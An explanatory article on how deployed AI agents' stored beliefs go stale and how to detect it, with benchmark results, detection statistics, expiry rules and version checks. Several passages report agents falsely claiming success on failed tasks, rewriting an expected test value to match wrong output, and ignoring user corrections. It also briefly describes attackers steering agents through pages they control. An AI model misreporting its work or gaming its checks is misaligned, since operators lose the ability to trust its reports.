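# Detecting when a deployed AI agent's picture of the world has gone stale

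## How an agent's picture of the world goes out of date

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built on a language model, that reads inputs and takes actions over many steps to carry out a task. It relies on information it obtained earlier, such as facts learned in training, a web page it read an hour ago, a note it wrote last week, or a reading that a tool returned. Some of this information becomes outdated as the world changes. The problem is older than language models. Designers of search engines had to decide how often to revisit a page, and designers of databases had to decide when to recompute a stored result. An agent, however, acts directly on the information it has, often without a person checking it first.

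### The loop and its copies

Mature agent systems all run an explicit loop, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build them. The model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again. The software that runs this loop around the model is called the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, describes several parts, including a context manager that selects the text the model sees at each turn, an action interface that turns the model's output into operations such as a database query or a payment, and a state store that keeps the conversation history, plans, files and memory records.

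Suppose an agent buys supplies for a chain of cafés and works for weeks from stored prices, stock levels and supplier rules. Its records for paper cups list a price of 40 dollars a case at the cheapest supplier, 120 cases in the storeroom, and free delivery on orders of 20 cases or more. A stored belief is anything the agent treats as true of the world now, and this agent keeps its stored beliefs in four places.

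- **Weights**, the numbers inside the model that training sets. They hold what cups cost, and who sold them, up to the date when the training data ends.
- **Context**, the text in front of the model at a given step. This morning's stock report may still be there in the afternoon, after the cafés have used six more cases.
- **Memory**, the notes that survive from one session to the next. The free-delivery rule sits in a note three weeks old.
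- **Caches behind tools**, copies that a tool consults in place of the world. The price tool may read a table that a nightly job fills from the supplier's site.

With a cache, an agent can make a fresh call and still get an old answer. If the nightly job breaks, the price tool becomes a frozen feed, an input that keeps arriving but repeats old content. Stale web caches produce the same effect, and old documents can too. In March 2026, after press reports about outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that one incident involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) also carried the statement.

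*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation similar to the café example. One agent runs 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days, with a catalog of 1,372 products. Orders arrive three days after the agent places them, so it has to plan for stock it does not yet hold. It works from a running conversation and a notebook that remains when the harness compresses the conversation, but it cannot see customer demand or missed sales. Four of the five models tested did worse than a simple rule-based method of inventory control. Shi and colleagues link this to trouble with feasible actions, stock commitments and learning from feedback, so the result measures much more than outdated beliefs.

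### What counts as stale

An agent's belief is stale if it was true when the agent recorded it but is no longer true. Formally, if x(t) is the true value of some fact at time t, and the agent recorded the value v at time t₀, then the belief is stale at a later time t if x(t₀) = v but x(t) ≠ v. Divergence is a broader term for any mismatch between the world and the agent's inputs or stored beliefs.

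Much of an agent's memory records what happened when it took an action, and the same action may have different outcomes on different days. *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026), which describes a system for checking agent memory, defines each memory as a triple (s, a, s′) of a situation, an action and the outcome that followed. At time t, the environment responds to action a in situation s with an outcome drawn from a probability distribution Qₜ(· | s, a). A memory recorded at time tᵢ is out of date when the distribution at tᵢ differs from the current one. Yin and Du include changes in which the visible outcome stays the same and only its consequence differs. For example, the café agent may get the usual confirmation for an order of 20 cases, but the invoice now includes a delivery charge.

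Three other failures can look like staleness from outside. One is a record that was never true, where x(t₀) ≠ v. If the agent misread 40 dollars as 4, the record was wrong from the start, and its age did not cause the error. *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026), which studies agents that work from a briefing written in advance, makes this distinction with the phrase "staleness, not ignorance". Every item in its briefing was true at handover.

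Another is goal drift. The agent has the right price, stock level and delivery rule, but it begins to hoard cups because it is now pursuing bulk discounts instead of keeping the cafés supplied cheaply, so updating its facts would not help.

An agent can also stop following its instructions. The manager may tell it never to use a certain supplier, but weeks later the instruction has dropped out of the context, or is still there but has no effect. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, reports that agents violate a user's earlier correction most of the time, even when the correction is in their context. In those cases, the agent has the information but fails to comply with it. Permissions are a borderline case. If the manager withdraws a spending approval and nobody tells the agent, its belief that it may spend 5,000 dollars is stale, even though it concerns an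 instruction.

All of these can occur together in a long run, so a falling score alone does not show whether the agent has an outdated picture or has lost an instruction. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an earlier simulation with a single vending machine, performance often deteriorated over time even though every sub-task was very simple.

### Abrupt, gradual and curated divergence

Whether anyone can notice a gap between the agent's picture and the world depends largely on how the gap opens. In an abrupt divergence, the whole gap opens at once. For example, on day 12 the cup supplier raises its free-delivery threshold from 20 cases to 50. The agent keeps ordering 20 cases at a time, so each 800-dollar order now costs 60 dollars more. The extra charge appears on an invoice that goes to the accounts department.

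Gradual divergence grows in steps too small to distinguish from ordinary noise. The agent calculates its stock of cups by adding deliveries and subtracting the use that the cafés report. Half a case a day goes missing unrecorded, but reported use varies by several cases from day to day, so the loss isn't noticeable on any single day. After 60 days, the record is 30 cases too high, a quarter of the 120 cases the agent started with.

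In curated divergence, someone selects, delays or alters what the agent sees. Suppose the café agent compares prices through an online service run by the supplier it buys from. A rival cuts its price from 42 dollars a case to 36, but the service still shows 42, so the agent keeps paying its supplier 40. The service didn't have to invent a price, because 42 dollars was the rival's real price until last week. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the reusable procedures known as agent skills, lists a closely related security threat, in which an attacker who controls a web page that a skill visits can change what the skill does without editing the skill itself. Whoever controls what the agent sees also chooses the timing, and can introduce the error all at once or a few cents at a time, whichever the agent's operator is less likely to notice.

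### Why nothing looks wrong

An order for 20 cases is still valid if the delivery rule has changed, so the supplier's system accepts it. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes a personal assistant that reimburses a friend for dinner. The assistant looks up the friend's phone number, finds the matching payment account, sends the money and stores the account for next time. Before a later session, the number passes to a different contact, with no notification or log entry. When asked to pay the friend again, the assistant finds its note, skips the lookup and sends the money to the wrong person. The note accurately records what the assistant saw, and it was the right note to retrieve.

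To measure the damage, Ren and Zhang built a benchmark of 787 tasks in simulated apps. An agent attempted each task in six episodes. After the third, they silently changed a database record that the correct answer depended on, and in matched control runs they left it unchanged. On the 700 tasks in the main comparison, the accuracy of an agent with ordinary retrieval memory fell from 83.4% to 18.4% once the record had changed. An agent with no memory, which solved every task from scratch, scored 68.9%. The agent with memory also took 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target, such as payments to the wrong person, while the agent without memory took one. Every change in this test affected a record that mattered, so the figures measure the harm from a relevant change but don't measure how often such changes happen.

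Wu and colleagues found a similar drop in a different simulated world, where paths close and price bands move without notice. Their agent succeeded on 85.8% of steps that used briefing items that were still true, but on only 6.3% of steps whose items no longer were. They ran a model with 8 billion parameters, and Ren and Zhang ran models with 27 and 35 billion, all small by current standards. A stronger model might recover better after a failed action, but it would have no more warning before the first failure.

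Cross-checking the records against each other does not help either. In the café ledger, deliveries minus reported use exactly equals recorded stock, and this will stay true no matter how many cups disappear. Yin and Du point out that a stale memory can agree with all of an agent's past experience and still contradict the present environment, and that an agent reflecting on an obsolete map may keep justifying the same plan.

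If a supplier raised its delivery threshold yesterday and the agent last updated its records two days ago, those records are the same as they would be if the threshold had not changed. Any check that reads only those records is therefore equally likely to raise an alarm whether or not the threshold changed, and better reasoning cannot alter that. The age of a record can justify suspicion, given some idea of how often such rules change, but it is also the same in both cases. To detect a change, an agent needs evidence that differs depending on whether the change happened, such as an invoice, a new reading or a second source.

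*Code as Agent Harness* argues that without a formal shared record of the program's state, programming agents cannot reliably detect when their understanding diverges from the actual state, but that running the code gives them an external signal.

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) says that signals of that kind "cannot hallucinate". *'We may be flying blind'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports related research from Amazon Web Services, which found that when agents reason for too long without checking their environment, their assumptions about it drift further from reality as the chain of reasoning grows. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) directly tests a separate matter, whether a model uses contrary evidence once it has it.

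### Detection delay and false alarms

Outside evidence is usually noisy, so a detector needs a threshold for how much evidence triggers an alarm. Two quantities describe how well the threshold works. Detection delay is the number of steps between a change and the alarm it causes, and mean time to false alarm is the average number of steps before the detector fires when nothing has changed.

Suppose that a camera in the café storeroom gives a rough estimate of the stock each evening, and the agent marks a day as odd when the estimate differs from its record by more than a set limit. While the record is right, noise alone makes one day in 20 odd. After a large, sudden loss of stock, one day in two is odd. The agent could raise an alarm at the first odd day, or wait for two or three in a row. If the days are independent and each is odd with probability p, the average wait for k odd days in a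 row is (1 − pᵏ) / (pᵏ(1 − p)), which gives these figures:

| Alarm after | Mean time to false alarm | Mean detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 odd day | 20 days | 2 days |
| 2 odd days in a row | 420 days | 6 days |
| 3 odd days in a row | 8,420 days | 14 days |

Requiring repetition filters out noise but also delays true alarms. A better camera could improve both columns, but with the same readings the operator can only choose a row. Yin and Du use a rule of this form in GLOVE, which verifies a memory only after a set number of consecutive surprising outcomes. They describe the choice of that number as a tradeoff between sensitivity and robustness to noise.

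Small changes take much longer to detect. If the loss raises the share of odd days only from one in 20 to one in 10, the two-day rule takes 110 days on average to catch it. Large catalogs need a stricter rule because false alarms add up across products. An agent that applied the two-day rule separately to each of AutoVend's 1,372 products would get about three false alarms a day, and a person who has to look into that many will probably stop looking. The three-day rule would reduce false alarms to one every six days, but it would leave a real loss in place for two weeks.

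### Longer runs

Agents' beliefs have increasing time to go stale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the 50% time horizon, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as the time a person takes to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. The agent's own running time may be quite different. METR (2026) estimates that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports that public models are rapidly improving in the abilities that matter for AI research, and that those abilities are getting harder to measure.

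When operators give agents longer jobs, people have fewer chances to notice that something has changed. Suppose an agent relies on 200 stored beliefs, each of which changes independently about once in 1,000 days. The chance that at least one changes is below 1% during a one-hour run and 18% during a one-day run. Over 30 days, there would be six changes on average.

Few agent systems were built to look for drift. Jiang and colleagues started from about 180 candidate papers on agent skills, kept 65, analysed 24 systems in depth and concluded that proactive drift detection "remains largely absent from current systems". Their search ended in February 2025, with one later paper added, so the finding describes an earlier generation of agents. GLOVE, ERRAND and the benchmark of Ren and Zhang came afterwards, and all three begin with the criticism that existing memory systems trust a stored belief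 until something happens to contradict it.

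## What language models notice without help

The model would be the most convenient detector of stale beliefs, because it already reads everything the agent reads and has learned in training how one fact bears on another. In tests published between October 2025 and November 2026, models could often work out that a belief was outdated when asked about it, but were much less likely to do so in the middle of other work.

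### Changes that nobody states

The STALE benchmark (Chao and colleagues, May 2026) gives models indirect evidence that a fact has changed. In each of its 400 expert-validated scenarios, a user mentions a fact about their life, and a later conversation implies but never states that it is no longer true. Unrelated conversations surround the two, and the whole text can run to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

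Suppose a user says in March that she cycles to work. In June, while asking for recipes she can cook sitting down, she mentions that she broke her leg on Saturday. She never says she has stopped cycling, so a model has to connect a remark about her health with a belief about her commute to see that the March note no longer holds. The note is an undermined fact. STALE also contains plain changed facts, where both remarks are about the same thing. For example, the user might instead complain in June about the price of her new monthly rail pass.

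Each scenario comes with three queries, which makes 1,200 in all. For the cyclist they might be:

- **State resolution**, which asks directly about the old belief. Does she still cycle to work?
- **Premise resistance**, which builds the old belief into the question. Which bike route should she take to the office tomorrow? A good answer points out the broken leg.
- **Implicit policy adaptation**, which sets a task that depends on the new situation without mentioning it. Plan her Monday so that she is at her desk by nine.

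The table gives the percentage of correct answers in May 2026.

| Query | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed fact, asked directly | 92 | 76 | 35 | 30 |
| Changed fact, presupposed | 30 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Changed fact, task | 71 | 39 | 29 | 11 |
| Undermined fact, asked directly | 69 | 42 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Undermined fact, presupposed | 14 | 3.5 | 2 | 0 |
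| Undermined fact, task | 55 | 23 | 17 | 1.5 |
| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 15.7 | 8.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, was right 92% of the time when asked directly about a changed fact, but 30% of the time when the question presupposed the old one. The evidence was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the question was framed.

Agents usually receive requests that assume a fact still holds, rather than questions about whether it does. For example, a manager who tells the café agent to order 20 cases of cups "so that delivery is free" is assuming that the old delivery rule still applies. An operator should therefore expect a result closer to 30% than 92%, although STALE tests conversations about personal life, not purchasing, and another language model marked the answers.

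Newer models don't all do better. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) recasts the undermined-fact scenarios as episodes in which one agent leaves a team, four teammates change the shared state, and the agent returns. With a simple baseline memory, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% and a July 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 22.1%. Because the format differs, these scores can be compared with each other but not with those in the table.

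### Why new evidence loses to old

An agent that runs for months can't keep its whole history in context, so a memory system stores notes and retrieves a few for each query. Chao and colleagues tested five existing memory systems, all using GPT-4o-mini. Only one, LightMem, beat the plain model, scoring 17.8% against 8.7%.

LightMem included the new evidence among the 20 notes it retrieved for 77.5% of the direct and presupposing questions. When it did, it still answered 56.1% of the direct questions and 99.0% of the presupposing ones wrongly. In most cases it had also retrieved the old note, generally at the top of the list, and nothing marked that note as outdated.

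LightMem could have marked the old note as outdated earlier, when the new evidence arrived. At that point it looks up the three most similar notes in memory. The outdated note was among them in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem flagged only 3.3% of those outdated notes for an update. Overall, it corrected the old note in about one case in 50.

Similarity search is a poor way to choose between two versions of a fact, because both match the question. *StaleBench* (Murshed, November 2026) tested this with 892 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. On the 468 facts held out for testing, a standard search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of questions. Deleting outdated versions also helped when the search ranked the right version first. Murshed compared two memories that returned the same first statement for every question, only one of which had deleted the outdated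 versions. When the notes carried no dates, models that read from the cleaned memory were more accurate, by 29.5 percentage points for one model and 65.6 for another.

CUPMEM, the fix that Chao and colleagues propose, moves the check for stale notes to when new information is stored. When the user mentions her broken leg, CUPMEM extracts the change in her state and looks for stored notes that it might affect. It checks notes about health, notes in other areas that a health problem could affect, such as transport and exercise, and a few more from a search of the whole memory. A language model then decides whether to keep each note, mark it stale, replace it or mark the current state as unknown. It marks the cycling note stale and marks how she gets to work as unknown, since she hasn't said how she travels now. When she later asks for a bike route, the system treats the old note as history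 and rejects the premise that she still cycles.

With CUPMEM, GPT-4o-mini's overall score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%, higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's score without it. Most of the gain came from questions about the old belief. On questions that presupposed the old belief, the score rose from zero to 78% for changed facts and 75% for undermined ones. On tasks, it scored 32% for changed facts and 43% for undermined ones, below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 71% and 55%, so a weak model with well-kept notes still often failed to act on them.

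Xiong and colleagues ran CUPMEM with a larger Qwen model on 60 of the undermined-fact scenarios, and it scored 80.6% overall and 75% on tasks. CUPMEM used about 2.0 million tokens per episode, nine times as many as the simpler methods, which scored around 30%. Their own method, which checks notes only when an agent returns to work, scored 58.9% with 0.5 million tokens. CUPMEM also depends on a fixed list of areas of life and the links between them. A purchasing agent would need a different list, and the search could easily miss a dependency that its designer left out.

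### The date and the passage of time

A model could doubt an old note without new evidence if it knew how much time had passed. That requires a sense of the present date, which models mostly take from their training data. In August 2026, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues measured this sense of the date in two ways in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They asked models for the current year, and they gave them openings such as "In 2021 there" to see whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense or in the present or future. The year at which the past tense stops being more likely shows where the model places the present. Across 13 models without further training, that year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

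A date in the prompt changed the year models stated in 94.6% of trials, but it changed the year implied by their verb tenses in only 1.7%. A model that gives today's date correctly may therefore still write as if its training data were current. The experiments used fairly small open models and didn't test whether the mismatch leads to bad decisions.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, looked at decisions. They wrote conversations in which an agent had already looked something up and the user then asked about it again after a gap. People judged whether the agent should repeat the lookup or answer from what it had. A share price that is an hour old calls for a new lookup, and the text of an archived document does not. The score averages two rates:

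score = ½ × (share of "look again" cases where the model looked again + share of "answer directly" cases where it answered directly)

In an October 2025 test of 18 models, a model that always checked again would score 50%, as would one that never did. The best model scored just over 55% when messages had no timestamps, and none scored above 65% when they did.

Adding timestamps made most models call tools more often, whether or not people saw a need. Models also called tools again more often as conversations got longer, regardless of how much time had passed, so they may have been using the number of messages as a rough measure of age. Six Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in their written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases. A general reminder to consider elapsed time did little. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, and training on part of the data produced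 large gains in small models, which suggests that the weakness comes from habit. All of these models predate the current generation.

Models are also bad at estimating how long their own work takes. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, April 2026) found that models' forecasts for 68 tasks were four to seven times too long, because they predicted the minutes a person would need for work that took them seconds. In tasks with many steps, the estimates were off by a factor of five to ten. An agent that has to decide whether a price is too old to use should therefore get the elapsed time from a clock.

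### Rules that change in the middle of a task

In other experiments, the world changes while the agent is working, and the agent's own results reflect the change. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in October 2026 on 256 decision problems in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In each problem, a hidden rule determines which of four actions is best for a given set of measurements. The agent can test invented cases to learn the rule, then handles batches of real cases and receives a score for each choice. Partway through, the rule changes without notice. One measurement stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third starts to count in the opposite direction.

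On a scale where random choice scores 0% and perfect choice scores 100%, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Sol 61.9%. The other six models scored lower, down to 8.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Six of the eight models had learned enough before the change for a drop to show, and their scores fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after it. In the last two batches, all six were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

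Wang and colleagues also asked the agents to describe the rule just before the change and again at the end. The two descriptions were identical in 36.3% of the episodes that qualified for this comparison, and in 65.6% for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol. In these cases, the agents had seen their scores drop but still gave the old rule. Agents were especially poor at noticing that a familiar measurement had reversed its effect. In 17.7% of episodes, an agent identified the measurement that had gone and its replacement but missed the reversal, compared with 4.1% for the opposite mistake.

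Making the agents test more cases raised the number of different trials from 33.9 to 53.8 per episode, but the average score fell by two points. Within a given model, though, the agent described the change better in episodes where it repeated trials from before the change. Repeating an old trial gives the agent a direct comparison instead of just another result to explain. Choosing which old trials to repeat is the problem of testing a memory by acting in the environment.

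Models do better when a change visibly breaks something. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) took tasks that agents could solve from a command line and altered one condition that the usual solution relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. On the main set of 140 tasks, in September 2026, average success across seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. Telling the agent what had changed recovered 71.7% of the average loss.

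Many agents had noticed a change. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 each recognised it in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5% of attempts and Grok 4.20 in only 47.1%. Weaker models often repeated the command that had just failed. An operator who counts only failed tasks would therefore overstate how many changes go unnoticed. A failed command is also unusually clear evidence of a change, and the café's agent gets no such evidence because the supplier accepts the order for 20 cases.

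A language model seems to notice a change sooner when its prompt says that one might happen. In *RoboThink* (2026), a model watches a robot arm and estimates a steady error in its movements so that the controller can correct it. When the error reversed midway, the model reported the reversal one call late. With a sentence added to the prompt saying that the error might change and asking for the most recent one, the model reported the reversal at its first opportunity. In results from November 2026 with no error present, the robot succeeded slightly less often with the added sentence (89% of episodes) than without it (91%).

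*BlindToChange* (2026) reports a similar pattern from October 2026 for real-world changes. Agents could find these changes when asked but often missed them when the request didn't mention them. It also matters when a model reasons. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave small Qwen models files whose locks kept toggling. Each notice named the file but not its new state, so the agent had to work out from the history whether the file was now locked. When Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning first, it tended to give the outdated state. In the October 2026 tests, reasoning just before each action accounted for most of the drop in commands that broke a lock, and keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt added little.

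### When an agent checks its own work

Many agents check their results before they finish, which could catch an error caused by a stale belief. In September 2026, Luo, Wei and colleagues examined ten command-line agents in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* They found the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the computer's state from then, and ran the official test on it. They could then compare the agent's verdict with the test result.

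The agents checked their work 99.5% of the time. When a check reported an error, there was one 92.7% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.4% of wrong solutions, and a solution that passed was correct 51.5% of the time. The agents repaired about half of the errors they found.

The 51.5% depends on how many solutions were wrong to begin with. Suppose 30 of 100 first solutions are right. The agents passed about 90% of right solutions and nearly 39% of wrong ones, so they would pass 27 of the 30 right solutions and 27 of the 70 wrong ones, and only about half of the passed solutions would be right. Stale beliefs are usually rarer than wrong solutions. If five of an agent's 100 stored beliefs were stale and the same rates applied, the check would flag three of the five, along with about nine of the 95 good ones. Most beliefs that passed would be sound, but three in four flags would be false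 alarms, and two stale beliefs would go undetected.

The rates could well be worse for stale beliefs, because the agent may use the same belief in its work and in its check. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in engineering simulations. In 28.5% of the failed submissions it analysed in November 2026, the agent's program and the values it was tested against shared an unchecked assumption or error. In one task, the model Kimi K3 misread a property of a material and calculated the expected result from the same misreading. In another, the model had the correct expected value but replaced it with one that matched its wrong output. Likewise, if the café agent checks an order against its three-week-old note on delivery, the order will pass.

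Agents repeat their mistaken beliefs in their final reports. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' reports with the actual state of the database in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. In results from June 2026, agents that explicitly signal completion reported success on 75.8% of the tasks they failed. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89% across the study's two benchmarks, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Even so, an operator can't treat a report of success as evidence that the agent's beliefs were up to date.

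### What never reaches the model

In all but the last few of these tests, the model had some evidence of the change, and a better model could have used it better. Kadu, Gopal and Singh (2026) point out in *EnvOS* that an agent may also fail this kind of test because the update never reached it. They built test environments in which a value changes after the agent reads it and before the agent acts on it, and confirmed in advance that each change took effect and that the task could still be solved. In October 2026, whether agents caught the change varied with the model and with the interface through which it saw the software.

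A model's answer depends on its weights, its input and chance. If the input would be the same whether or not a fact had changed, the model can't tell the two situations apart. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

odds of a change after reading = odds before × P(input | change) / P(input | no change)

Suppose that suppliers change their delivery rules about once in 1,000 days and the café agent's note is 30 days old. The chance that the rule has changed is about 3%. If nothing related to the rule has reached the agent, the fraction in the formula equals one and the chance stays at 3%, however capable the model is. Now suppose an email from the supplier mentions "updated terms", a phrase that appears in half of its emails after a delivery rule change and in one in 20 otherwise. The fraction is ten, and the chance rises to about 23%,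 which makes the supplier's site worth a quick look. A strong model may notice the phrase when a weak one misses it, but without the email neither has any evidence of a change. Gradual and curated divergence can both keep the fraction at or near one, as with the café's missing cups and the supplier's price-comparison service.

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in September 2026. When a stale note was the only relevant information in the prompt, the models followed it 92% to 100% of the time, and the larger ones did so most consistently. When the prompt also contained the current value from an authoritative source, the three larger models ignored the stale note almost completely. Hu and Ramachandran then made the stale note more convincing, in particular by giving it a later date than the current value. In the strongest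 version, the smallest model followed the note 63% of the time and the largest followed it every time. The larger models could read the dates correctly, and the false date misled them more.

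## Timestamps, expiry dates and version checks

The methods of detecting a stale belief that need the least computation compare two times or two version numbers, without examining the belief's content. Ordinary software can do this almost instantly, without a language model. These checks measure how old a copy is, or whether someone has changed the original since the copy was made. Passing or failing one doesn't establish whether the copy is true.

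### Three times for one record

A price in the café agent's memory has three times attached to it. Event time is when the price took effect, record time is when some system copied it from the supplier, and fetch time is when the agent got it from that system.

Suppose the supplier raises the price of cups from 40 dollars a case to 44 at nine on Tuesday morning. The nightly job that copies the supplier's prices last worked at two on Friday morning. At noon on Tuesday the agent calls the price tool, gets 40 dollars, and stores the price with the time of the call. The price is seconds old by fetch time but 106 hours old by record time. The record time would reveal the fault, because a table that a nightly job fills should never be much more than a day old. If the agent calls the tool again, it gets the same old price with a new fetch time.

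A value with an old event time may still be correct, as when a price that took effect in March still applies in June. The agent mainly needs the record time, so a tool should return it with each value, and the agent should keep it when copying the value into a note. Otherwise each new copy makes the information look newer. Some search services return a page without the time they fetched it, which leaves the agent with no record time. The harness can also calculate the value's age, as in one of the settings Cheng and colleagues tested, so that the model doesn't have to subtract dates.

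### Age of information

Network engineers have a standard measure of how old a receiver's knowledge is. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, define it as

Δ(t) = t − u(t)

where t is the present time and u(t) is the timestamp of the newest update received so far. Between updates, the age grows by one hour every hour. When an update arrives, the age drops to however old that update already is, so a graph of it looks like the teeth of a saw.

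If the nightly job copies the prices every 24 hours and the new table reaches the agent two hours later, the age falls to two hours each day and climbs to 26 before the next table arrives. Yates and colleagues give a general formula for the average age. When every update takes the same time T to arrive, it becomes

average age = T + E[Y²] / (2E[Y])

where Y is the gap between updates and E[·] means the average. Gaps of exactly 24 hours give an average age of 2 + 12 = 14 hours. If the copies came at random times, still once a day on average, the average age would be 26 hours, because the agent spends more of its time in the long gaps than in the short ones. Sending updates more often can even make matters worse. If they have to queue, the receiver gets a backlog of old ones, and a slower rate would keep it better informed.

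Age of information doesn't depend on how fast the source changes. *Information Freshness in Cache Updating Systems* (2020) instead uses binary freshness, which is 1 while the copy matches the latest version at the source and 0 otherwise. If the source changes at random, on average λ times a day, and the cache updates at random, on average c times a day, the copy is fresh for a fraction c / (c + λ) of the time. With one update a day, the average age of information is the same for a price that changes every 50 days as for one that changes hourly, but the first is fresh 98% of the time and the second 4%.

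Maatouk, Assaad and Ephremides (2020), in *The Age of Incorrect Information*, combine the size of an error with how long it has lasted:

age of incorrect information = f(t) × g(X, X̂)

X is the true value and X̂ is the receiver's copy. The function g measures the gap between them and is zero when they match. It can treat all errors alike, grow with the square of the error, or ignore errors below some limit. The function f never decreases during an error. In the simplest version, f is the time since the copy was last right. The paper's example is an overheating machine, where the damage gets worse the longer the controller fails to react.

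In the café example, the recorded price of 40 dollars is 103 hours old just before nine on Tuesday, but its age of incorrect information is zero. At noon the record is 106 hours old and its age of incorrect information is three hours. Age of incorrect information tracks the harm much better, but calculating it requires the true price. In the system that Maatouk and colleagues study, the sender sees the true value and decides when to transmit. A supplier could do that for its customers, but the café agent can't calculate the measure itself because it has only the record's age and an estimate of how often such prices change.

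### Expiry periods

An expiry period turns that estimate into a rule. If a fact changes at random λ times a day, the chance that it has changed by the time a record is a days old is 1 − e^(−λa). To keep that chance below some limit p, the agent should stop relying on the record after

a = −ln(1 − p) / λ

days. With a 5% limit, a delivery rule that changes about once in 1,000 days gets a lifetime of 51 days. A price that changes every 50 days gets two and a half.

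Under this rule, 95% of the delivery notes that expire are still correct, so expiry is better treated as a schedule for rechecking notes than as a sign that they are wrong. It can also be slow to catch a change. If the supplier changes its rule the day after the agent records it, the outdated note stays in use for another 50 days. A shorter lifetime reduces that delay but causes more unnecessary checks.

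The formula assumes that changes are equally likely at any time, but many aren't. If a supplier revises its terms every January, the agent has good reason to distrust a note from December, even a recent one. A date from the source itself, such as "prices valid until 30 June", is more useful than a guess from averages, if the supplier keeps its word. The harm from old information also grows at different rates. Yates and colleagues note that as the last reading ages, the error in estimating a stable system levels off, while the error for an unstable system grows exponentially. An old reading of a refrigerator's temperature may therefore remain usable while the thermostat works, but not after the thermostat fails.

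### Heartbeats and silence

Expiry periods apply to single records, while heartbeats test whether the channel that delivers the records still works. A heartbeat is a short message that a system sends on a fixed schedule, even when it has nothing new to report. The receiver runs a countdown, called a watchdog timer, that restarts with each heartbeat and raises an alarm if it reaches zero. If a price server sends a heartbeat every ten minutes and the network rarely delays one by more than a minute, an 11-minute timer will detect a dead connection quickly with few false alarms.

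Many feeds send an update only when something changes, so silence could mean that nothing has changed or that the feed has stopped. If updates arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, the chance of receiving none in τ hours is e^(−λτ). With an average of six updates an hour, the chance of an hour without any is e^(−6), or about 0.25%.

A one-hour timer raises a false alarm after 67 hours on average. Although any single gap is unlikely to last an hour, the timer restarts after every update, so it has many chances to run out. The mean time to false alarm is (e^(λτ) − 1) / λ, and the table gives the figures for other settings at the same rate of six updates an hour.

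| Alarm after a silence of | Chance that a given period of that length is silent | Mean time to false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5% | 3.2 hours |
| 1 hour | 0.25% | 2.8 days |
| 90 minutes | 0.01% | 56 days |
| 2 hours | 0.0006% | 3.1 years |

Waiting two hours instead of one before raising an alarm makes false alarms about 400 times rarer and delays detection of a feed that really has stopped by at most one hour. The 400-fold reduction assumes that updates arrive at random and at a steady rate. A supplier that changes nothing overnight would trip a two-hour timer every evening, so the operator would need separate settings for day and night.

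A heartbeat also shows only that the part that sends it is working. In the Tuesday example, the price tool could send heartbeats and answer every call while the job behind it failed for four nights. The operator can fix this by having the job itself restart the timer only after it writes a new table. Even then, a job that copied an outdated version of the supplier's page from a web cache would finish normally and restart the timer.

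### Version checks

If the source numbers its versions, the agent can compare the version it read with the one that is current when it acts, instead of guessing from the information's age whether it is out of date. For the café's order of cups, this would work as follows.

1. The agent reads the supplier's terms, which offer free delivery from 20 cases. They are version 17.
2. The supplier raises the threshold to 50 cases, which makes the terms version 18.
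3. The agent submits an order for 20 cases on condition that version 17 still applies.
4. The supplier's system finds version 18, refuses the order and returns the new terms.
5. The agent decides again, and may order 50 cases or go to another supplier.

Databases and web services have long offered conditional writes of this kind. The supplier's system has to support them, though.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) applies the method to several agents that edit the same code. Its system, STORM, keeps a version number for each file and checks every file an agent has read, including those it isn't about to change. When STORM rejects an edit, it returns the file's current text, the differences since the agent last read it, and a list of other files that have changed since the agent read them. It also briefly reserves the file for the rejected agent, so that two agents don't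 keep causing each other's edits to be rejected.

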